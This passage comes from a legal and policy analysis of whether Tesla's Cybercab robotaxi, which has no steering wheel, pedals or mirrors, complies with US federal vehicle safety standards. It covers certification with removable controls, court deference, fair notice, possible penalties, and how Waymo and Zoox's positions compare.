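| Names a part | Foot control in No. 135, manual turn-signal control in No. 108 | Very weak |

### Certifying with controls that come off

Tesla could instead accept that the standards apply and claim that the Cybercab meets them. It would fit the car with a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, certify it with them installed, and remove them before passengers get in.

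Such equipment exists. *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) reports three first-hand sightings of a Cybercab by February 2026, each time with full controls at one of its two seats and a person driving. Teslarati (2026) reports that earlier test cars at the Texas factory had temporary steering wheels and pedals, and that about 14 Cybercabs without steering wheels stood in the outbound lot on 17 April.

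None of this shows that Tesla used the controls to certify the car. Ordinary testing is enough to explain them, and the blog's author points out that California requires a human behind the wheel when a car runs on Tesla's driver-assistance software. The cars seen in April weaken the argument that Tesla certified the car this way if they left the production line without ever having controls, because the Safety Act requires each vehicle to comply. Fitting a pedal to a test car does not make later cars without one compliant.

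If Tesla did fit controls to every car, it would have to explain why it could take them off again. U.S. Code's *Making safety devices and elements inoperative* (2023) contains the make-inoperative prohibition, which applies when:

- a manufacturer, distributor, dealer, rental company or repair business acts knowingly;
- it makes inoperative any part of a device or design element; and
- someone installed that device or element to comply with an applicable safety standard.

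An exception applies if the company reasonably believes that nobody will use the vehicle in that condition, other than for testing or a similar purpose during maintenance or repair.

If Tesla relied on a pedal to meet the brake standard, the prohibition would bar the company from removing it. The removal would be deliberate, and the exception would not apply because Tesla would know that the car was about to carry passengers.

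Tesla could reply that a detached pedal is not inoperative because staff can put it back in minutes, but that seems weak, since nobody can press the pedal while it is detached. It could also reply that no "applicable" standard requires a pedal in a driverless car. This repeats the inapplicability argument, and if that argument is correct, Tesla never needed the temporary pedal.

If Tesla removes the controls before it introduces the car into interstate commerce, it violates the basic ban in section 30112, because the car has no pedal at that point. If Tesla removes them afterwards, it faces the make-inoperative prohibition.

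There are two possible ways around the prohibition. Section 30122 lets NHTSA define "make inoperative" by regulation and exempt a person from the prohibition where this is consistent with safety, so NHTSA could write a rule that allows detachable controls. The prohibition also does not list private owners, so a customer who bought a Cybercab with a detachable wheel could probably remove it at home. Tesla cannot do the same with its own taxis, because it remains their manufacturer while it operates them.

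If the Cybercab had temporary controls, one of its seats would count under the 2022 crash-protection rules as a driver's seat when the steering wheel was in place and as a passenger seat when it was not. Tesla would therefore also have to show that the car complied in both conditions. Ford, whose planned car also had two modes, asked for an exemption.

### Doing the same job by other means

Tesla could also argue that the Cybercab meets the standards in substance if it stops as quickly as a car with a brake pedal and its cameras detect whatever a driver would see in a mirror. Zoox made a broader version of this argument in 2022.

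The main objection is that Congress, in the Act, made equal overall safety a ground for an exemption, subject to a yearly limit. If equal safety already amounted to compliance, no manufacturer would need that exemption, and the limit would restrict nobody.

Tesla would have a stronger case on rear visibility, although the standard still requires mirrors. NHTSA told Google that it needed tests before it could decide whether a computer was "as well informed" as a human driver, but it has since accepted that a careful manufacturer can certify compliance without an official test.

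Equal performance does count where a provision specifies only a result, such as a stopping distance, but it cannot supply a missing foot control.

Tesla might claim that some other device is a foot control. A small brake switch fixed to the floor could be enough if it met the standard's test requirements, because the rule does not require anyone to use it on an ordinary trip. But Rivers describes Tesla as fairly open about the car not having a foot control.

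### Relying on rules that have not yet changed

NHTSA has proposed to remove the foot-control requirement for cars like the Cybercab and plans to revise the mirror rule. Tesla could argue that it makes no sense to enforce requirements that the agency itself considers unnecessary.

A proposed change to the standards does not make the Cybercab compliant, because Tesla certifies each car to the standards in effect on the day it builds the car. Stanciuc wrote that the brake proposal would remove one of the requirements that the Cybercab "currently does not meet". Even a final brake rule would leave the mirror requirement in place.

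The published defenses of Tesla, including Tesla North's claim about "updated" standards, mostly rest on this point. Axios reported that Tesla has long bet that it needs no permission because the Trump administration is dropping the rules in its way. That is quite a good prediction about policy, but it does not explain how a car built in 2026 meets the standards in force that year. Nobody appears to have published a detailed legal defense of the certification.

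### How a court would read the standards

If Tesla and NHTSA cannot agree, a federal judge may have to decide what the standards mean and how much weight to give NHTSA's reading. The Supreme Court set out its current approach to that second question in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (Kagan, 2019).

James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, first applied for disability benefits in 1982, and the Department of Veterans Affairs denied his claim. It reopened his case in 2006 and granted benefits, but only from that year. Kisor had found new service records that might have entitled him to earlier payments, but the department decided they were not "relevant" under its regulation. An appeals court thought the word was ambiguous and accepted the department's reading. The Supreme Court kept the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of their own ambiguous regulations, but it sent the case back because the appeals court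 had deferred too quickly.

After *Kisor*, a court proceeds in three stages:

1. It studies the regulation's text, structure, history and purpose. If only one reasonable meaning remains, the court applies it, whatever the agency thinks.
2. If the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous, the court asks whether the agency's reading is a reasonable one.
3. If so, the court defers only if the reading is the agency's official and considered position, draws on its expertise and does not unfairly surprise the companies it regulates.

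A court would probably find the foot-brake rule unambiguous, because "foot control" has no ordinary meaning that includes a signal from a computer. Tesla could point to the rule's purpose of making sure that cars stop safely, but courts use purpose to choose between possible meanings and would be unlikely to use it to delete a requirement. NHTSA would therefore not need the court to defer to its interpretation in order to win.

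*Kisor* could help Tesla on provisions about the driver. If a court decided that "occupant" clearly excludes a computer, it would give no weight to NHTSA's contrary reading in the Google letter. If the court found the definition ambiguous, NHTSA would have to explain why it treated a computer as the driver in 2016 but insisted on an occupant in 2022. Kagan noted that the Court has rarely deferred to a reading that conflicts with an earlier one. She also cited an old case about an agency's letters to third parties as an example of courts deferring without enough attention to context.

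NHTSA also cannot penalize Tesla just for disregarding the Google letter. As Kagan explained, an agency bringing an enforcement action must rely on a rule that went through public notice and comment. A court can use the letter to help interpret Standard No. 135, but only the standard binds Tesla.

In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes, so courts may also stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of their own rules. That would matter little to the dispute over the brake pedal, because NHTSA's case relies on the text of the rule.

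### The fair-notice defense

Tesla could lose the argument about what a standard means and still avoid a recall if NHTSA had not made the meaning clear in advance. Chrysler won on this ground in 1998. Edwards (1998), in *United States of America v. Chrysler Corporation*, wrote the opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington. (Chrysler's lawyer was John Roberts, now the Chief Justice.)

The case involved about 91,000 Chrysler Cirrus and Dodge Stratus cars from model year 1995. Standard No. 210 requires seat belt anchorages to withstand a force that rises to 3,000 pounds over 30 seconds and stays there for another 10. The tester pulls on the belt with a metal block shaped like a human pelvis, but the standard did not specify where on the seat to put the block.

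Chrysler put the test device against the seat back, and the anchorages passed. In 1995 a laboratory working for NHTSA placed it further forward, and one anchorage failed after about 24 seconds, at 2,829 pounds. Chrysler repeated the laboratory's test and got similar results, but it refused to recall the cars because it had followed a permissible procedure. NHTSA issued a final decision of noncompliance in June 1996 and sued.

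The trial court found that Chrysler had used reasonable care and could not have known how NHTSA read the standard. It ordered a recall anyway, reasoning that a recall does not require notice. The appeals court reversed. Edwards saw no real difference between violating a regulation and failing to comply with it, and reasoned that a recall takes a company's money just as a fine does. When no safety defect is at issue, NHTSA cannot order a recall for noncompliance unless it has given fair notice of what the standard requires.

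The test is whether a company acting in good faith could identify the agency's expectations with "ascertainable certainty". Chrysler could not, because NHTSA relied on a general notice from 1991 that did not mention the block. NHTSA's own diagram showed the block against the seat back, and the agency had tested other cars that way.

The decision binds federal trial courts in Washington, but a court in Texas could disagree with it. Tesla could still raise the defense in any court, because the decision relies partly on the constitutional right to due process, which applies nationwide.

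### Whether Tesla had notice

Tesla's position on the foot brake is very different from Chrysler's. Standard No. 210 left out a detail of the test, whereas Standard No. 135 specifies the part that the Cybercab lacks. NHTSA had also explained its view several times before Tesla started production.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1995 | NHTSA adopts the rule requiring a foot control |
| February 2016 | NHTSA tells Google that the rule's "plain language" applies to a car that only a computer drives |
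| December 2020 | NHTSA takes the position that a manufacturer cannot certify a car without a brake pedal to this rule |
| March 2022 | NHTSA warns that more rule changes are probably needed before a maker can sell a car without manual controls |
| June 2025 | Zoox acknowledges NHTSA's view that certain hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors are mandatory |
| February to April 2026 | Tesla starts building Cybercabs without driver controls |
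| 10 September 2026 | NHTSA states its view of the foot-control rule to Tesla in the Special Order |

Tesla could correctly object that NHTSA confined the Google letter to Google's facts, but NHTSA's reasoning about the foot brake depended on the wording of the rule, which is the same for every passenger car. Tesla could also point out that the Zoox case ended in an exemption, not a ruling. But fair notice concerns whether a company could tell what the agency required, and the Zoox case gave Tesla notice of NHTSA's view even though it did not establish that the view was correct.

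*Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) reports comments made to Ars Technica by Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA who now teaches environmental law at UCLA. She also thinks NHTSA made clear through the Zoox case that it expects developers of driverless vehicles to go through the exemption process. She called it "gobsmacking" that Tesla had ignored this, and thought the investigation probably showed that the agency was "super frustrated with Tesla".

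A manufacturer whose car complies with the standards does not have to apply for an exemption, even if the agency expects it to. But Carlson's view is damaging to Tesla as evidence that the company had notice of that expectation, because she knows how the agency communicates with manufacturers.

The fair-notice defense is stronger for other provisions. The Google letter did not clearly state that a car must have mirrors, so Tesla could say that it relied on the letter, at least until the Zoox papers of 2025 made NHTSA's position clearer. NHTSA has given conflicting answers on provisions about the driver, and Edwards wrote that an agency is "hard pressed" to show fair notice when its earlier actions conflict with its current reading.

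Tesla could also argue that the agency had misled it if an official had privately told the company that its approach was acceptable during the years of contact that Moravy described. Nothing public suggests that this happened.

### What would follow if the certification failed

A finding against Tesla could lead to a long court case. In the Chrysler dispute, more than three years passed between the failed test in July 1995 and the appeals court's decision in October 1998. A case that began in early 2027 and moved at the same pace would end in 2030, probably well after NHTSA had changed the brake rule.

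Tesla might not be able to postpone a recall for that long. The appeals court refused to suspend the order against Chrysler while it considered the case, so Chrysler had to start notifying owners and offering repairs before it won.

The Safety Act lets a manufacturer remedy a recalled car by repairing it, replacing it or refunding the price. For taxis that Tesla owns, only a repair makes much sense. Tesla would have to permanently fit pedals, mirrors and a turn-signal control, and probably a steering wheel. It has already done some of this work on test cars, but it might prefer to take the taxis out of service.

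Tesla would also face civil penalties. At the maximum of $27,874 per violation listed in the eCFR, one violation for each of 1,000 cars would total $27,874,000. The penalty per car would be slightly less than the $30,000 price that Musk promised to beat. The government might also try to count more than one violation per car. The same maximum applies to building a noncomplying car, issuing a false certificate and making safety equipment inoperative. If a court accepted all three for every Cybercab, the penalties would total $83,622,000 for 1,000 cars and reach the cap of $139,356,994 at about 1,667 cars.

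These are maximums, and the government may ask for less. In *United States v. Chrysler Corp* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1998), the government sought penalties for Chrysler's failure to act once the company knew how NHTSA read the standard, but not for its original certification. If the government took the same approach with Tesla, it would probably focus on what the company did after the Special Order of 10 September.

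Tesla could ask NHTSA to excuse it from a recall on the ground that the noncompliance is inconsequential to safety. A successful petition would spare Tesla only the recall. The agency does grant such petitions. In *DaimlerChrysler Corporation, Grant of Petition for Decision of Inconsequential Noncompliance* (2008), for example, it excused a breach of one paragraph of the rules on tire-information placards. A missing brake pedal is a much bigger departure, but NHTSA has helped Tesla's case by stating that it can drop the pedal requirement without harming safety.

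A late exemption would do more, though Claims Journal (2026) reported in September that Tesla had not requested one. NHTSA could now apply an exemption to cars already built, but Tesla would have to concede that those cars do not meet the standards. The exemption might not protect Tesla from penalties for the period before it took effect.

This option gets worse as the fleet grows. If Tesla used a tenth of its factory's annual capacity of 125,000 cars, it would build 6,250 Cybercabs in six months, far more than an exemption could cover.

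A settlement like Zoox's would be quicker, but if the terms were the same, Tesla would have to stop charging for rides and stop claiming that the cars comply. Tesla could try to negotiate better terms, for instance by agreeing to limit production until the new rules take effect.

NHTSA might also finish those rules before it decides the case. Axios suggested that Tesla was betting on this as well as on its reading of the current standards. The new rules would not cover the older cars, but the agency would have less reason to spend years in court over a design it now allowed. It could close the audit with a penalty or a late exemption for those cars.

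## How Tesla's position compares with other driverless-vehicle makers

Most companies that run or plan robotaxis in the United States have avoided a dispute like Tesla's with NHTSA by using cars with a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors. Tesla's older robotaxi service also uses such a car, the Model Y. When NHTSA questioned Tesla in September 2026, the Cybercab appears to have been the only robotaxi in paid US service with neither driver controls nor an exemption.

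The table shows the position on 10 September 2026, the date of NHTSA's Special Order. None of the entries appears to have changed by early December.

| Vehicle | Driver controls | Legal basis under the FMVSS | Limit on numbers | Right to charge fares | Open NHTSA question about certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Cybercab | None permanently attached | Tesla's own certification, no exemption | None while the certificate stands | Yes, with state permission | Yes, AQ26002 |
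| Tesla Model Y robotaxi | Yes | Ordinary certification | None | Yes, with state permission | None known |
| Zoox | No | Part 555 exemption from parts of eight standards | 2,500 a year, 5,000 in all | Yes, with state and local approval | No; NHTSA closed its audit in August 2025 |
| Waymo (Jaguar I-PACE and Ojai) | Yes | Ordinary certification | None | Yes, with state permission | None known |
| Nuro, Lucid and Uber (Lucid Gravity) | Yes | Ordinary certification | None | Yes, with state permission | None known |
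| May Mobility (Toyota Sienna) | Yes | Ordinary certification | None | Yes, with state permission | None known |
| Avride (Hyundai Ioniq 5) | Yes | Ordinary certification | None | Yes, with state permission | None known |

Nuro now supplies driving software for a robotaxi it is developing with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. Like the startups May Mobility and Avride, Nuro starts from a production car that people can also buy and drive, so its legal position should be much the same as Waymo's.

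### How keeping the controls avoids the problem

The FMVSS govern how manufacturers build and equip cars, and don't require anyone to sit in the driver's seat during a trip. A company can therefore add sensors, a computer and driving software to a car that its manufacturer has certified, and operate it with the driver's seat empty. The car still has a brake pedal, though it may go unused for months, so a laboratory can run the official brake test.

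Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, has for years added its driving system to vehicles that the manufacturer has certified. According to Waymo (2020), Fiat Chrysler sold it modified Pacifica minivans and certified them as compliant with all applicable federal safety standards. The two companies then jointly installed Waymo's system, and Waymo ran thousands of extra tests with a person driving, with the system driving and a trained driver at the wheel, and with the system driving and nobody inside.

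A company that adds a driverless system to a certified car has to leave the required equipment working. If it removed the brake pedal, it would face the same question that NHTSA asked Tesla about the make-inoperative prohibition.

Waymo has kept steering wheels and pedals in its vehicles, though it has shown interest in removing them. Its earlier purpose-built car, the Firefly, could run without these controls, but Waymo added them, according to Digital Trends. In 2019 the company urged NHTSA to give priority to changing rules that assume a human driver. Waymo (2021) announced a van from Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely, and promised that riders would "one day" have an interior without a steering wheel or pedals. Notebookcheck reported that Zeekr told visitors at a museum display that it planned to remove the controls when federal regulations allowed. The van, now called the Ojai,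 went into service with the controls.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Peña, appeared at the same Senate hearing as Moravy in February 2026. In *Written Testimony*, Peña (2026) asked Congress to have the FMVSS updated "to remove requirements for manual controls" in vehicles designed for autonomous use. Waymo, Tesla's largest competitor, evidently sees the current rules as an obstacle to a car like the Cybercab.

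### Whether Waymo has an exemption

Some accounts put Waymo alongside Zoox as a company that took the exemption route. The available documents point clearly the other way.

In 2015, Google asked NHTSA for interpretations, not an exemption. By March 2025, Waymo had been selling driverless rides for years, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that month that NHTSA had never granted an exemption to an autonomous passenger vehicle. In his testimony, Peña does not mention Waymo holding or seeking one.

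The Ojai's recall record is also consistent with ordinary certification. In early 2025 Geely reported that 30 vans built for the US might not comply with one paragraph of Standard No. 208, on crash protection, because of a software bug in a sensor that detects an occupant's weight. According to the recall report published by NHTSA, only one had reached the United States, and the other 29 were still at the factory. The recall shows that Geely treated the van as subject to the usual rules, though a recall alone does not prove that a vehicle has no exemption, because an exempted vehicle must still meet every other standard.

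The import figures are stronger evidence that Waymo is not relying on an exemption for the Ojai. Waymo has imported more than 3,200 Ojais, over 2,600 of them in 2026, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo imports more than 3,200 Zeekr-built Ojai robo-taxis despite 102.5% tariffs*. A Part 555 exemption on the grounds open to a large manufacturer could not cover that many vehicles in a year. A demonstration exemption has no such cap, but it would not suit Waymo's ordinary taxi business.

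Waymo has sought an exemption from a different set of rules, which may explain some of the confusion. Together with Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, it asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration for a five-year exemption from the rules on placing warning devices around stopped trucks. According to the agency's notice of the application, the companies wanted to use beacons mounted on the cab instead. Those rules cover how commercial trucks are operated and don't affect whether a robotaxi meets the FMVSS.

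Waymo's permits to carry paying passengers in California come from the state and are not exemptions from the FMVSS either.

### Delay and scale

Tesla was the fastest to go from first showing its vehicle publicly to offering a paid ride. The Cybercab took just under 23 months, compared with about four years and eight months for Waymo's Ojai and about five years and eight months for Zoox. Waymo began offering free rides in the Ojai on 28 May 2026 (Lewinsky, *Waymo Opens Zeekr Ojai Robotaxi to All US Riders*). It opened the Ojai to paying customers in August, after California regulators cleared it (Newmobility.news, *Waymo unleashes its Swedish-Chinese Zeekr robotaxi in San Francisco*, 2026).

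Keeping the controls therefore did not make the new van quick to launch. More importantly, Waymo didn't have to wait for the van, because it could use any suitable certified car. The Ojai had not yet carried a paying passenger in January 2026, but Waymo was already providing more than 450,000 paid driverless trips a week in four states, according to its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed that month with California's Public Utilities Commission.

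GM shelved the Cruise Origin in July 2024 while it was still waiting for an exemption. On the same day, according to InsideEVs, news came out that Waymo was bringing its Zeekr van to the United States. Waymo's van did not need an exemption.

NHTSA (2025) called its Part 555 exemption process "not well suited" to timely decisions on automated vehicles. The process has since become faster, but Zoox still waited more than 11 months.

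An exemption limits fleet size more than the other options do. The cap will not limit Zoox's small fleet for some time, but a company planning a fleet of Waymo's size would soon reach it. Waymo has already imported about 30 times as many Ojais as Zoox had vehicles when Zoox received its exemption, though not all are in service. In August, more than 500 were at the Arizona site where Waymo installs its equipment.

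As long as Tesla's certificate stands, Tesla is as free from the federal cap as Waymo is. States can still restrict where driverless cars operate. In November 2026 California barred them from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the country. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported that Waymo had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas.

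### What it costs to keep a steering wheel

CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* (2026) puts the price of Waymo's base Ojai at up to $38,500, which a 102.5 percent tariff raises to about $78,000. Waymo's sensors and computers add about $25,000, a rough estimate, for a total of about $103,000 before installation. Musk has promised to sell the Cybercab for less than $30,000.

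The steering wheel and pedals account for very little of that difference. The tariff alone accounts for more than $39,000, and much of the rest comes from Waymo's use of lidar and radar as well as cameras. NHTSA estimated in 2022 that the controls cost about $995 per vehicle, or about $3.2 million for Waymo's 3,200 Ojais. For Tesla, that would be a little over 3 percent of a $30,000 price, and about $124 million a year if its factory ran at its full capacity of 125,000 cars.

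The loss of space matters more, especially in a small car. WardsAuto noted that a steering wheel and pedals would take up a significant part of the Cybercab's cabin and might confuse passengers about when to intervene. Keeping passengers out of the driver's seat, which works well for Waymo, leaves four seats available in a five-seat car but would leave only one in the two-seat Cybercab. To offer both seats, Tesla would have to let passengers sit at the controls.

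An exemption lets a manufacturer use the space inside the vehicle as it likes, but the manufacturer must spread the cost of a special vehicle over a small number of cars. It must also keep reporting data, as part of what Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* calls an "enhanced oversight framework". Tesla avoids such conditions by self-certifying that the Cybercab meets the federal standards.

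### Legal risk

A company that keeps the manual controls faces the least risk under the FMVSS. NHTSA can still find an ordinary fault, like the sensor bug in the first Zeekr vans, but it has no reason to challenge the whole design.

Zoox faces moderate risk. It no longer has to defend its old certification, but it will need to renew its exemption to keep building vehicles if the new standards are not ready when the exemption expires in July 2028.

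Tesla carries the greatest risk, because NHTSA could reject the certification of every Cybercab at once. InsideEVs' *Feds Reviewing Self-Certified Zoox Robotaxi After Public Road Debut* described Zoox in 2023 as the only maker of a purpose-built robotaxi to have certified its own vehicle. That one earlier attempt ended with Zoox removing its claims of full compliance, the law firm Husch Blackwell reported in 2025. But Tesla has some protection that Zoox lacked, because it could continue its taxi service with the Model Y if it had to withdraw the Cybercabs.

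Compliance with the federal standards does not measure how safely a vehicle drives. When NHTSA's findings on Zoox became known in 2025, Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo who studies autonomous vehicles, pointed out that they did not show that the vehicle was inherently unsafe or how well it could handle traffic. Waymo's vehicles have the required controls, but the company issued two recalls in November 2026 over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

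The value to Tesla of taking the extra risk depends on how soon NHTSA changes the standards. If the new brake and mirror rules arrive in early 2027, Waymo can order vans without steering wheels and Zoox can build beyond its cap, so Tesla's head start will last only a few months. If the rules take years, Tesla could gain a large advantage, but it might also have to recall a large number of cars.

### Whether the difference is fair

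Axios judged that Tesla's position could give it a "huge advantage" over Zoox unless NHTSA challenged that position. Neither Zoox nor Waymo appears to have publicly called this unfair. Complaining would be awkward for Zoox, which made much the same argument as Tesla in 2022. Both companies also want NHTSA to relax the standards, and publicly criticizing the Cybercab's missing controls might not help them.

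The closest thing to an industry view comes from Auto Innovators (2022), the carmakers' trade group, and predates the Cybercab. Supporting the GM and Ford petitions, the group called Part 555 "the only viable pathway currently" for driverless vehicles that do not conform to the standards. That is compatible with Tesla's position, since Tesla maintains that the Cybercab does conform. But GM and Ford evidently believed that they needed an exemption before leaving out or disabling the controls, and GM lost years by seeking one. If NHTSA let Tesla's certification stand without explaining why, both companies would have good reason to feel that their caution had put them at a disadvantage.

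Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, contrasts Zoox, which asked for a narrow permission, with Tesla, which declared itself compliant. She adds that self-certification is the normal procedure and that Tesla "has not invented a shortcut". That is a fair description of the procedure Tesla used. Any unfairness would come from NHTSA applying the foot-control rule to Zoox but not to Tesla.

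Exemptions also raise a fairness problem, because the government grants them to one company at a time. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) made Zoox's exemption sound like official favor. The criticism has some merit, since NHTSA can widen Zoox's operating limits as its technology advances. But any manufacturer can apply, and Tesla had not when NHTSA began its audit. A general change to the standards would treat the companies more equally than exempting Zoox or staying silent about Tesla would. Until then, Morrison has promised that NHTSA will act as the "cop on the beat", in an interview carried by PBS News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*.
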